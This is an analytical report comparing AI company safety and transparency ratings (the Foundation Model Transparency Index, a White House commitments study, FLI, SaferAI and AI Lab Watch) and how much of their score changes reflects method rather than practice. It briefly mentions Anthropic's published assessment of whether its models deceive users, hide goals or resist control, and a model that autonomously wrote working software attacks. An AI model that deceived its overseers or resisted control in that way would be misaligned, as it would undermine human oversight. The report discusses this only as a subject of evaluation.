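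Yes-or-no scoring also misses some changes in how much detail companies disclose. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer of language models, reported using exactly 768 chips of one kind and 2,048 of another in training. For its next model, it gave a total of about 1,500 chips and an approximate split. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) cite this in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* as a loss of precision that did not change the score.

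### The three editions

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Mean score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 (Meta) | 85 (the group behind StarCoder, a coding model) | 95 (IBM) |
| Lowest score | 12 (Amazon) | 33 (Adept) | 14 (Midjourney and xAI) |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | New list of 100, with 9 unchanged |
| Who compiled the evidence | The researchers | The companies | The companies for 7, the researchers for 6 |

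Six companies appear in all three editions. Some of their earlier scores below come from subtracting the changes that the two papers report.

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mean of the six | 36 | 54 | 43 |

One passage in the 2025 paper gives scores of 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta, which differ from those in its table, but only the table's scores are consistent with the paper's overall mean. Mistral, which has no 2023 score, fell from 55 in 2024 to 18 in 2025. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists first scores of 32 for DeepSeek, 26 for Alibaba and 14 for xAI.

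The six companies' gain since 2023 came entirely from AI21 Labs and Amazon. The other four, the best-known frontier developers, averaged 44.5 in 2023, 51.8 in 2024 and 38.3 in 2025, a net drop of about six points. The index changed over that period, so the drop may not mean that they became less open.

### From 2023 to 2024: same questions, new reports

For the first edition, the researchers searched the internet for what each company had published. For the second, they asked the companies to report on all 100 indicators and allowed them to include previously unpublished information. Both editions used the same indicators and the same standard for a yes.

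The mean rose by 21 points in about half a year. New companies account for little of the rise, because the eight developers in both editions gained 19 points on average. The new reports account for much more of it, since Bommasani and colleagues found that information companies first disclosed during the process added 14.2 points to the average score. Without that information, the 2024 mean would have been about 44, seven points above the 2023 mean. Those seven points could include points for material that companies had published between the editions and for documents that the researchers had missed in their first search.

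For three developers, the researchers scored the same model both times. AI21 Labs gained 50 points on Jurassic-2, Meta gained 6 on Llama 2, and OpenAI gained 1 on GPT-4. AI21 Labs tripled its score with a model it had released before the first edition. The public learned more about the model, since the company released its first model card for Jurassic-2 and an estimate of the carbon emissions from training it. But the 50 points are not evidence that the company had become more careful in building or testing its models.

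The gains were also uneven across subjects. Disclosure about computing power rose from 17 to 51 percent of the available points, about the rules for a model's behaviour from 23 to 69 percent, and about data labour from 17 to 50 percent. The data labour score rose largely because several developers clarified that they used no outside workers. The score for access to training data fell from 20 to 7 percent, which Bommasani and colleagues link to the legal risk of revealing copyrighted, private or illegal material.

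Twelve of the 14 developers described their models' risks, but only five had published an evaluation of unintentional harms such as bias, and only four had published one of deliberate misuse. A company could have earned the point for describing risks by copying a standard list into its documentation, without testing anything.

The first step is therefore fairly strong evidence that most of the companies researchers approached disclosed more to the public when asked directly, as measured against a fixed list. It is weak evidence that companies had become more open on their own initiative, because much of the information appeared only after the researchers asked for it.

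### From 2024 to 2025: new questions and a higher bar

The researchers planned from the start to revise the indicators, as they explained in the paper that introduced the project, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023). For the third edition, they wrote 55 new indicators, made another 36 by adapting, splitting or merging old ones, and left nine unchanged.

Several questions on the new list are harder than those on the old one. Companies used to earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one, but now they must say which capabilities they specifically trained for in the last stage of development. A company that claims outsiders can reproduce its tests now has to publish the code and the prompts.

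Other questions became easier. Companies now have to name only their five largest sources of a given kind of data. They can also get credit for saying that they lack information and naming the firm that has it, such as a cloud provider that knows how much energy the training used. A company that disclosed as much as before would probably have lost points overall, but the totals don't show how many.

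The mean fell 17 points between 2024 and 2025, from 58 to 41, mostly because the index covered different companies. The nine developers in both editions fell only six points on average, from 55 to 49. Five developers averaging about 63 left the index, and four newcomers averaging 21.5 joined it. Stanford CRFM's headline that companies "score worse this year" is correct for seven of the nine, but the fall in the mean overstates how much they declined.

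The six-point average drop would have been larger without big gains by two companies. IBM rose from 64 to 95, and Writer, which sells language models to businesses, rose from 56 to 72. The seven companies that declined lost almost 15 points on average.

Some of the decline may also come from how the researchers got their evidence. All nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025, so the researchers compiled the evidence for them, with help from an AI agent that searched for documents. Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 scored about twice as high on average as those that did not. Wan and colleagues attribute this mainly to the non-public information that companies can include in their own reports, but add that secretive companies may also be less willing to write one.

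Anthropic's five-point fall could easily come from this change alone, although its staff engaged extensively with the researchers' draft. Across all 13 companies, corrections and additional disclosures during the few weeks of the response period raised scores by an average of 9.7 points. The scores of AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic and Google all fell by less than that, so their declines are too small to interpret.

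Mistral lost 37 points, but the researchers had switched from scoring one of its open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, to scoring one that it keeps private. Mistral also did not write its own report. OpenAI lost 14 points and Meta lost 29, even though each wrote its own report both times.

To control for the new questions, Wan and colleagues also compared what the same companies had disclosed on the same subjects in different years. They found several pieces of information that companies had once given and now withheld:

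- OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024, but named none in 2025.
- OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4 explained how reviewers and automated systems caught misuse, with penalties from warnings to bans. The documentation for its o3 model said much less about enforcement.
- Meta listed the kinds of harmful behaviour it tried to prevent in Llama 2. It published no such list for Llama 4, and no technical report.
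- AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data, its computing power and its carbon emissions in 2024, and none of them in 2025.

These examples are better evidence of a retreat than the totals, because stricter questions cannot explain them. They don't show how large the retreat was, and most concern subjects other than safety. The exceptions are OpenAI's enforcement of its usage rules and Meta's list of harmful behaviours, which outsiders would need to check whether the companies' safeguards work.

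The rankings support the same conclusion. Among the six companies scored in both years, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023, but last and second-last in 2025. All six were scored on the same new list of questions, so a generally higher standard would not reverse their order, though the new questions could still favour some companies over others.

Companies also became less willing to take part, regardless of which indicators were used. Stanford CRFM reports that 74 percent of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report in 2024, compared with 30 percent in 2025. The researchers contacted more companies in 2025, which may have lowered the rate. Z.ai did not respond, and Microsoft and Nvidia declined. One company said its team was too busy.

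### How much of the index concerns safety

A company can do well on safety disclosures and still get a low total, because most of the 100 indicators cover other subjects. The table shows the percentage of available points that five frontier developers earned on selected subjects in 2025.

| Subject | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
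| Risks | 5 | 60 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 32 |
| Safeguards in the model | 5 | 80 | 80 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 37 |
| Monitoring after release | 7 | 57 | 71 | 43 | 29 | 0 | 43 |
| Acquiring training data | 12 | 25 | 8 | 33 | 33 | 0 | 31 |
| Computing power | 9 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 22 | 11 | 26 |

On the 17 indicators in the first three rows, OpenAI earned 12 points, Anthropic 11, Google 6, Meta 3 and xAI none. OpenAI's total of 35 is low mainly because the company keeps its data, computing power and model design secret. A transparency index can reasonably cover those subjects, but they are weak evidence of whether OpenAI's safety commitments have deepened.

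The 2025 indicators cover some of the subjects in companies' safety frameworks. Seven of the 13 developers disclosed thresholds at which they would consider a risk too high. Five, not including Google, Meta or xAI, named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence on how well their safeguards work. Many of the indicators, including those on risk thresholds, whistleblower protection and promises to governments, are new and have no 2023 scores for comparison.

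### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the commitments: the original seven, eight that joined in September 2023, and Apple, which joined in July 2024. Two of the study's four authors, Rishi Bommasani and Kevin Klyman, also work on the transparency index, which uses a similar method.

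The scoring rubric divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the wording of the original text. For example, the commitment to protect model weights became three indicators: whether a company keeps the weights in a secure environment, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. A company that met two of the three got 67 percent for that commitment.

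The researchers used only what companies had published by December 31, 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. A zero means they found no adequate public evidence, so it does not prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, included a promise by the companies to publish their work.

The average company scored 53.3 percent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80.0, Google with 76.7 and Microsoft with 73.3. Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7, and Apple came last with 13.3. These are the percentages by commitment:

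| Commitment | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI | Average of all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92 |
| Public reporting | 100 | 86 | 71 | 71 | 64 |
| Research on societal risks | 50 | 100 | 75 | 75 | 55 |
| Sharing information | 100 | 75 | 75 | 100 | 53 |
| Red-teaming | 100 | 67 | 67 | 100 | 35 |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 0 | 67 | 67 | 67 | 35 |
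| Rewards for reporting flaws | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 34 |
| Protecting model weights | 67 | 33 | 0 | 67 | 23 |

The commitment on marking content had the highest average score, partly because of how it was scored. It covers only audio and images, and companies whose models produce neither met it automatically. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 83.9 percent, which would still be the highest of any commitment.

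Protecting model weights was the weakest area on both averages the paper gives for it, 17 percent in the abstract and 23 percent in the body. The averages differ because Palantir, a data-analysis company, gets zero in the text and full marks in the table. The higher average matches the study's overall mean, but it depends on full marks for a company that is not a frontier developer. Meta had published nothing that met any of the three indicators, and Anthropic was the only frontier developer to report a programme for detecting insider threats.

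The scoring was lenient in places because the promises were vague. Every company got a point for joining a forum to share information, since all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. The two scorers initially agreed on only 75.6 percent of the 480 scores, and the researchers attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording.

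### Why one set of scores cannot show a trend

OpenAI scored 83.3 percent because it had published evidence for 25 of the 30 indicators by the end of 2024. There is no matching score for July 2023, before it signed, so the result does not measure how much the company changed afterward. If OpenAI would already have met all 25 indicators, the pledge may have changed nothing. The researchers' search covered actions since the beginning of 2023, so a company could earn points for something it had done six months before signing.

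Comparing groups of companies does not solve this problem. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0 percent and the September signatories 44.6 percent, but both groups had more than 15 months to act before the cutoff, and Wang and colleagues think the commitments probably fitted the first group's business better to begin with. MIT Technology Review had also asked the original seven companies about their progress for an article published a year after they signed. The article described steps they had taken but gave no scores.

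The study and the transparency index can't be combined into a trend either, because they cover different sets of companies and use different indicators. In December 2024, according to the study's text, 11 of 16 companies had published nothing adequate on how they protected model weights. In the index a year later, 8 of 13 developers had disclosed such measures. Wan and colleagues also say that their own project prompted some of the new disclosures.

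### Other scores from 2023

Wang and colleagues cite three other 2023 assessments that each compared AI companies with a government text. One used the European Parliament's draft of the EU AI Act, another used an AI risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and the third, by Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, used recommendations from the British government.

Each of these assessments could serve as a baseline if someone scored the companies' current policies against the same text. For the European assessment, that would mean using the 2023 draft of the law, which the EU revised before adopting it. The original results are not comparable with FLI's or SaferAI's later scores, because those ratings use different criteria and scales. A company that met half of a government's recommendations in 2023 and scored 34 percent from SaferAI in 2025 could have improved or declined.

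The White House study would be easier to turn into a time series. Wang and colleagues published the reasons and sources for all 480 scores, so another team could apply the same 30 indicators to evidence from 2026. That team could also use documents from before July 2023 to reconstruct what each company had disclosed before making the promise.

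## Whether the ratings agree with one another

By mid-July 2025, FLI, SaferAI and AI Lab Watch had all scored Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All three ranked Anthropic first but disagreed on most of the lower ranks. FLI and SaferAI published their results on the same day, and two of the five companies had gone up in one rating and down in the other.

### The order of the five companies

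| Company | FLI | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| xAI | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Meta | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation coefficient measures how closely two orders match. It is 1 if they are identical, -1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 on average if they are unrelated. For *n* companies without ties, the formula is:

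coefficient = 1 - 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² - 1))

FLI and SaferAI agree on the ranks of Anthropic and OpenAI, differ by one place on Google DeepMind and xAI, and differ by two places on Meta. The squared differences add up to 6, so the Spearman coefficient is 1 - 36 ÷ 120, or 0.7. AI Lab Watch's ranking has a coefficient of 0.8 with FLI's and 0.7 with SaferAI's.

A coefficient of 0.7 from only five companies is weak evidence that the two ratings agree. Of the 120 possible orders, 14 match FLI's at least as well as SaferAI's does, so a random order would match as well about 12 percent of the time.

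A small change in one score can also change the coefficient a lot. FLI scored xAI only 0.17 points above Meta, and the coefficient would have been 0.9 if their order had been reversed. It would also have been 0.9 if SaferAI had scored Google DeepMind above Meta instead of two percentage points below. SaferAI's scores were still changing by more than that. Meta's fell from 26 percent on June 24, when FLI copied the scores, to 22 percent when SaferAI published them in July.

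In its July 2026 edition, FLI ranked Meta ahead of xAI. Its ranking of the five companies now differs from SaferAI's December 2025 ranking only in the order of Google DeepMind and Meta, which gives a rank correlation coefficient of 0.9. But the two sets of scores are seven months apart, and SaferAI has since updated its ratings.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index mostly covers different subjects from FLI's index. Both scored seven of the same companies in December 2025, and the coefficient for those seven is 0.71. The largest disagreement is over xAI, which came fourth of the seven in FLI's index and last in the transparency index.

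The wide gaps between companies are more trustworthy than their exact rankings. In July 2025, FLI, SaferAI and AI Lab Watch all put Anthropic and OpenAI well ahead of Meta and xAI, by margins that a few different judgements would not have closed. Google DeepMind's position varies much more from one rating to another.

Semafor wrote that SaferAI's report "aligns with" FLI's because both found that companies were managing risks poorly or only adequately. The two reports agree on the level of the scores, which depends on what each rater requires for full marks. FLI, SaferAI and AI Lab Watch all set standards well above current practice, but their standards differ. Anthropic got 61 percent of the available points from FLI, 35 percent from SaferAI and 27 percent from AI Lab Watch.

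### Opposite movements in July 2025

FLI gave all five companies higher scores in July 2025 than in December 2024. SaferAI also raised its scores for xAI and Meta, with Meta's going from 14 to 22 percent according to TIME, but it lowered its scores for Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Anthropic's release of its Claude 4 models in May 2025 shows how both raters could be right. SaferAI marked the company down for dropping an insider-threat commitment from its framework just beforehand. With the release, Anthropic published a 30-page assessment of whether the models deceive users, hide goals or resist control, which FLI described in its grading sheets as the industry's first comprehensive assessment of its kind. SaferAI scored only the framework, so it could not give credit for the assessment. FLI's panel could consider both the framework and the assessment, and its grades for Anthropic also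 covered subjects such as legal structure and lobbying.

Stelling and colleagues make a similar argument about rankings, saying that their assessment and the broader ones measure different dimensions of safety practice, so the results complement each other.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the Future of Life Institute also grades safety frameworks as a separate domain, and both companies' grades there had risen since its first edition. So the two raters' scores moved in opposite directions even on the subject they both grade. Changes in method could explain both movements.

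SaferAI and FLI also measured change from different starting points. Anthropic updated its framework in autumn 2024, too late for SaferAI's first rating but before FLI stopped collecting evidence for its first. Only the change in SaferAI's score therefore reflects that update.

The disagreement over Google DeepMind is smaller than it appears from the totals. FLI lowered the company's grades in three of the six domains, including the one covering how it tests its models. Its total rose because FLI raised its grades for its framework and, above all, for Information Sharing. Without Information Sharing, Google DeepMind's average would have fallen from about 1.6 to 1.5. Part of that fall may be because FLI moved lobbying into the governance domain. Anthropic's average would still have risen without Information Sharing, though by less than half as much.

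A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the two reports did not account for all of the company's safety efforts. This complaint is fairer about SaferAI's rating, which left out the company's research. FLI considered that research in the Existential Safety domain and gave the company a D-.

### How much the raters borrow from one another

Agreement between two raters is weaker confirmation if one relied on the other. In July 2025, FLI's grading sheet for safety frameworks included SaferAI's percentages for every criterion and the totals, so the panel saw SaferAI's ratings before giving its own.

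The reviewers' scores only partly matched SaferAI's. They ranked Anthropic (2.15) above OpenAI (2.0), as SaferAI did, but gave Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI 1.5 each, although SaferAI's totals for those three ranged from 19 to 26 percent. The Future of Life Institute attributed the differences to the weights its reviewers had chosen.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) no longer uses SaferAI's scores in this way, which makes FLI's grades more independent. But in 2026 FLI still drew on SaferAI's underlying evidence and list of indicators, so SaferAI influences which questions FLI's panel asks and which passages it reads. If SaferAI's list omits something important, FLI's reviewers may overlook it too.

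For its Existential Safety domain, FLI uses AI Lab Watch's list of safety research and adds newer work and companies that Stein-Perlman did not cover. SaferAI has also used his work. Stelling and colleagues cite AI Lab Watch for the finding that Grok 4 exceeded the hacking thresholds in xAI's draft framework.

This borrowing does not explain the coefficient of 0.7, because the five companies would have finished in the same order if FLI's July 2025 scores had left out both Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety. It matters more for narrower claims. When FLI and SaferAI both rate Anthropic's framework above its rivals', their agreement is somewhat stronger evidence than one rating alone, but weaker than two independent ratings.

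The raters would share some errors even if they never read each other's work, because they all depend on what companies publish. If a company exaggerates how thoroughly it tested a model, all the raters could give the company too much credit.

### What research on ESG ratings found

Investors have had a similar problem with environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, which score companies on matters such as pollution, working conditions and lobbying. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, studied why six prominent agencies rate the same companies so differently. They divided the disagreement into three parts:

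- **Scope:** the agencies consider different subjects. One includes lobbying, for instance, and another leaves it out.
- **Measurement:** they assess the same subject differently. One judges working conditions by how many employees leave, and another by how many labour cases the company faces.
- **Weight:** they disagree about how much each subject should count, such as whether human rights matter more than lobbying.

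In an earlier version of the study, which covered five agencies, Berg and colleagues explained how they separated these parts. They sorted the agencies' 641 indicators into 64 shared categories and averaged each agency's indicators within a category. They then estimated the weights that best reproduced each agency's published ratings. A simple weighted average reproduced them with more than 90 percent accuracy, so the researchers could calculate how much of the disagreement came from each source.

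In the final version, Berg and colleagues attributed 56 percent of the disagreement to measurement, 38 percent to scope and 6 percent to weight. More than half of the disagreement would therefore have remained even if the raters had agreed on which subjects to cover and how much each should count.

In the earlier version, the correlation between two agencies' scores averaged 0.61 across 823 companies and ranged from 0.42 to 0.73. Credit ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's had a correlation of 0.99. Berg and colleagues note that creditworthiness has a fairly clear meaning, the probability that a borrower will default, while people are still working out what ESG performance means. AI safety is closer to ESG in this respect. The coefficient of 0.7 for FLI and SaferAI falls within the ESG range, but it is based on ranks instead of scores and covers only five companies.

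### Why Meta came third in one rating and last in another

Meta was the company on which FLI and SaferAI disagreed most in July 2025, and all three sources of disagreement played a part.

The difference in scope probably mattered most. FLI's panel gave Meta 1.5 for its safety framework, the subject SaferAI also rated, which tied it for third with Google DeepMind and xAI. Meta's average in FLI's other five domains was only 0.97, the lowest of the five companies, which put it last among them overall.

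Weight mattered too, even within the framework. These were SaferAI's scores on June 24, grouped into two halves:

| Company | Identifying and analysing risks | Treating and governing risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 27% | 44% | 36% |
| OpenAI | 30.5% | 37% | 34% |
| Meta | 34.5% | 17% | 26% |
| Google DeepMind | 24% | 19.5% | 22% |
| xAI | 18% | 20.5% | 19% |

Meta came first in one half of SaferAI's rating and last in the other, which covers risk treatment and governance. SaferAI weights the halves equally, which put Meta third. One of FLI's reviewers gave more weight to treatment and governance, arguing that understanding a risk is "kind of moot" if nobody has the power to act on it. Counting only those two dimensions would have put Meta last, using SaferAI's own scores. The choice of weights can therefore matter much more for a single company than the 6 percent in the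 ESG study might suggest.

The raters differ most clearly in how they measure commitments to pause development. SaferAI gave Meta 90 percent for its policy of halting development when it can't put adequate safeguards in place, compared with 50 percent for Anthropic and 10 percent each for Google DeepMind and xAI. FLI's panel reviewed the same frameworks and concluded that none of them, including Meta's, defined the conditions for a pause well enough. The reviewers wanted concrete triggers that outsiders could verify and a reliable way to enforce them. SaferAI gave credit for a clear policy, while FLI's reviewers considered whether anyone could hold the company to it. Raters who disagree about this could also disagree about whether a new version of a pause commitment is stronger than the old one.

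FLI and AI Lab Watch differed in a similar way over Meta's model testing. Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 model for help with weapons and cyberattacks, but published almost no details and no numerical results. FLI's panel gave Meta a D for Risk Assessment and gave an F to xAI, which had reported no such tests for Grok 3. AI Lab Watch gave both companies 1 percent. FLI's reviewers apparently gave Meta some credit for its unsupported statement, while Stein-Perlman gave it almost none.

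These examples are not enough to determine how much each source contributed to the disagreement over Meta. Berg and colleagues had scores on individual indicators for hundreds of companies, but FLI's panel grades only whole domains. SaferAI scores only frameworks, so scope is a likelier explanation here than it was for most ESG ratings.

### Reputation and the value of disagreement

Berg and colleagues also found what they call a rater effect. An agency that rated a company highly in one category tended to rate it highly in the others too, which suggests that the agency's overall opinion of the company influenced its individual judgements.

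A rater's overall impression of a company could affect many of its safety grades. Stein-Perlman made every judgement on AI Lab Watch himself, and FLI's reviewers can each grade a company in several domains. A reviewer who already thinks of Anthropic as the careful company may read an ambiguous passage in its favour. If raters share that impression, they could all rank Anthropic first partly because of its reputation. Anthropic may also be more careful than its rivals. FLI could help separate the two explanations by releasing each reviewer's grades without the reviewers' names, or by asking some reviewers to grade documents with the company's name removed, though reviewers could often identify the company from the writing.

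Making all the raters use one method would not necessarily help. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings because it would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could manipulate and discourage research into better ones. The same objection applies here, because if every rater used SaferAI's criteria, a company could improve all its ratings at once by rewriting a single document.

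Berg, Jay and colleagues also argue that ESG ratings contain useful information despite the disagreement, citing the relationship between the scores and stock returns. AI safety ratings have no comparable test yet. The worst harms they are meant to help prevent have not occurred, so nobody can check which rater's scores would have predicted them.

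## Separating change in practice from change in method

A company's safety score can change between two editions of a rating even if its practices do not. Outsiders can measure the effects of some of the causes from published data. For the FLI index, they can calculate exactly how much adding new companies changed the average and partly separate the effect of new indicators. They can't measure the effect of new reviewers, which could be larger than most of the score changes between the last two editions.

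### The parts of a change in score

For a single company, the change between two editions is a sum:

change in score = effect of practice + effect of disclosure + effect of indicators and weights + effect of raters + effect of the expected standard

Practice here includes both what a company does and what it commits to. The expected standard is what the same rater, looking at the same evidence, requires for a given grade. Each effect is how much the score would have changed if only that factor had changed. Changes in an industry average also include a coverage effect, because raters add and drop companies.

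How much of a score change is attributed to practice and how much to method can depend on which one an analyst considers first. Suppose a company writes its first whistleblowing policy just as a rater adds an indicator for such policies. Under the old indicators, the company would score 2.0 with or without the policy. Under the new ones, it would score 1.8 without the policy and 2.2 with it. The published score rises from 2.0 to 2.2. An analyst who starts with the new indicators would say that they lowered the score by 0.2 and that the policy then raised it by 0.4. An analyst who starts with the policy would say that it had no effect and that the new indicators raised the score by 0.2. Both are right, so there is no single correct answer when a rater changes its method just as companies change their practices.

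The four ratings differ in how much outsiders can work out:

| Source of change | What outsiders can calculate |
|---|---|
| Coverage | The exact effect, for any rating that publishes company scores |
| Indicators and weights | The effect of weights for SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, which publish them; for FLI, only a comparison of domains with and without new indicators |
| Disclosure | Part of it for the Transparency Index, whose researchers recorded what companies first revealed during the scoring; nothing for FLI |
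| Raters | No effect for AI Lab Watch, which had one rater; unknown for the others |
| Expected standard | Unknown for all four |
| Practice | Only what is left after subtracting everything else |

### New companies in the average

About two fifths of the fall in the average score in FLI's index between December 2025 and July 2026 came from adding a ninth company, Mistral, which scored 0.33. The average for all companies fell from 1.56 to 1.27, or by 0.28 before rounding. The average for the eight companies in both editions fell from 1.56 to 1.39, or by 0.16 before rounding. Adding Mistral accounts for the other 0.12.

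The same calculation works for the earlier editions:

| Period | Change for companies in both editions | Effect of coverage | Change in the average of all companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to July 2025 | +0.32 | -0.17 | +0.15 |
| July to December 2025 | +0.24 | -0.08 | +0.16 |
| December 2025 to July 2026 | -0.16 | -0.12 | -0.28 |
| Sum | +0.39 | -0.37 | +0.02 |

Each company that FLI added (DeepSeek, then Alibaba Cloud, then Mistral) came last in its first edition, so each addition lowered the average. Over the whole period, the average of all companies barely moved, from 1.25 to 1.27, but the average of the six companies in all four editions (the constant set) rose from 1.25 to 1.63.

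A reader who wants to know how careful the typical frontier developer is today should still use the average of all companies.

Even the constant set can mislead if a few companies account for most of the change. In July 2026, the eight companies' scores fell by a net total of 1.31 points, of which xAI and DeepSeek accounted for 1.07. The average of the other six fell only from 1.71 to 1.67.

### Domains with the same indicators

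The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says it can track how each company's practices evolve because it keeps its indicators "largely stable". It made a similar claim in December 2025. The claim has some merit, since FLI added only two indicators in July 2026, both in Current Harms. The 14 indicators in Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety have stayed the same since July 2025, apart from one minor name change.

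These three domains allow a test of how much the new indicators mattered in December 2025, when FLI changed the lists in the other three. The figures below use the domain scores in FLI's two 2025 reports:

| Company | Three domains with the same indicators | Three domains with changed indicators | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +0.47 | -0.40 | +0.03 |
| OpenAI | +0.56 | -0.13 | +0.21 |
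| Google DeepMind | +0.74 | -0.11 | +0.32 |
| Meta | +0.10 | -0.01 | +0.04 |
| xAI | +0.45 | -0.56 | -0.06 |
| Z.ai | +0.79 | +0.22 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek | +0.52 | +0.78 | +0.65 |

Every company scored higher where the indicators stayed the same, and all five Western companies scored lower where the indicators changed. Anthropic's overall score barely moved only because a large gain and a large loss almost cancelled out.

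This pattern could mean that the new indicators hid a real improvement. But some of the losses had other causes, such as Anthropic's decision to train on users' conversations by default. Some of the gains may also have come from the two reviewers who joined the panel for that edition. The comparison shows that the small overall changes are poor evidence that little had changed, but it can't show what caused the gains and losses behind them.

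The calculation is less precise for July 2026 because FLI published only letter grades for the domains. Leaving out Current Harms, the one domain with new indicators, makes the leaders' declines slightly larger. Anthropic's grows from 0.01 to about 0.10, OpenAI's from 0.03 to about 0.11, and Google DeepMind's from 0.07 to about 0.09. The new indicators on military use and serious incidents therefore don't explain why these companies' scores fell.

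From July 2025 to July 2026, the average score across the three domains with unchanged indicators rose by at least 0.2 for Anthropic, 0.3 for OpenAI and 0.4 for Google DeepMind, while their overall scores rose by only 0.02, 0.18 and 0.25. This is the longest comparison in FLI's data that uses the same questions throughout. It is some evidence that the companies' testing, frameworks and safety research had improved, or that they had disclosed more about them. However, the comparison does not account for changes in who answers the questions.

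### How much two departing reviewers could matter

Two of the eight reviewers left after the December 2025 edition, and Robert Trager joined. The effect of this turnover is unknown, but a hypothetical case illustrates how large it could be.

Suppose all eight December reviewers graded every domain, and the two who later left always graded one full letter (1.0 points) higher than the other six. Those two would have raised each company's December score by 2 × 1.0 ÷ 8, or 0.25. If Trager graded like the six who stayed, every score would fall by 0.25 in July even if no company changed its practices.

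The table compares this with what happened. The last column gives the difference between the two departing reviewers and the other six that would account for a company's entire change:

| Company | Actual change | Change after removing the hypothetical effect | Difference needed to explain the actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | -0.01 | +0.24 | 0.04 higher |
| OpenAI | -0.03 | +0.22 | 0.12 higher |
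| Google DeepMind | -0.07 | +0.18 | 0.28 higher |
| Alibaba Cloud | -0.11 | +0.14 | 0.44 higher |
| Z.ai | -0.24 | +0.01 | 0.96 higher |
| xAI | -0.52 | -0.27 | 2.08 higher |
| DeepSeek | -0.55 | -0.30 | 2.20 higher |
| Meta | +0.22 | +0.47 | 0.88 lower |

A full letter is a big difference between experts, but a much smaller one could explain the three leaders' declines. Google DeepMind's whole decline would be accounted for if the two departing reviewers had graded it one step higher than the others did (a B instead of a B-). To explain xAI's decline, they would have had to give it about a B- on average while the other six gave it an F. Turnover alone is therefore a plausible explanation for the leaders' declines but a poor one for xAI's.

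If the departing reviewers were instead the stricter ones, their absence raised the July scores and hid part of a real decline. The size of the effect could also vary by domain, because reviewers don't all grade every domain. In a domain that only three people had graded, including both who left, the same one-letter difference would have shifted the average score by 0.67.

Comparing companies with one another partly solves this problem. If the panel became stricter with every company by the same amount, all the scores would fall together, which would not explain why Meta gained 0.74 points relative to xAI. The comparison works less well near the bottom of the scale, where a company that already has an F for existential safety can't score much lower. It also shows only which companies improved relative to others, so if every company relaxed its safeguards equally, the comparison would show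 no change.

### When reviewers expect more

The six reviewers who graded both editions may have become stricter as models became more capable. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws in the first half of 2026 and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance. A reviewer might reasonably give a D to the same safeguards against hacking that deserved a C in 2025.

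A company's grade can fall because expectations have risen, even if its commitments haven't changed. The lower grade may be right as a measure of whether the company's safeguards are adequate for its models, but it is misleading as a measure of whether its commitments have deepened. FLI uses a single letter grade for both, and doesn't report how much of a change came from rising expectations.

### The case of Z.ai and DeepSeek

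We can use two Chinese companies' scores to test how much FLI's method affects its ratings. In December 2025, FLI added a structured account of Chinese regulation to its grading sheets, and Yi Zeng, who directs an AI safety institute in Beijing, joined the panel. In the same edition, Z.ai's score rose from 0.62 to 1.12 and DeepSeek's from 0.37 to 1.02.

If the new material or the new reviewer caused these gains, the Chinese companies should have gained more than the rest, especially in domains where Chinese law imposes duties. The changes by domain were:

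| Domain | Z.ai | DeepSeek | Average of the five Western companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | +1.15 | +1.00 | +0.74 |
| Current Harms | 0.00 | +0.82 | -0.65 |
| Safety Frameworks | +0.88 | +0.55 | +0.42 |
| Existential Safety | +0.33 | 0.00 | +0.22 |
| Governance & Accountability | -0.27 | -0.21 | +0.11 |
| Information Sharing | +0.92 | +1.74 | -0.19 |
| Overall | +0.50 | +0.65 | +0.11 |

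On average, Z.ai and DeepSeek gained 0.47 points more than the Western companies. About nine tenths of that difference came from Current Harms and Information Sharing. Chinese rules requiring companies to label AI-generated content and report incidents are relevant to both categories, and the Future of Life Institute says its reviewers gave credit for these duties.

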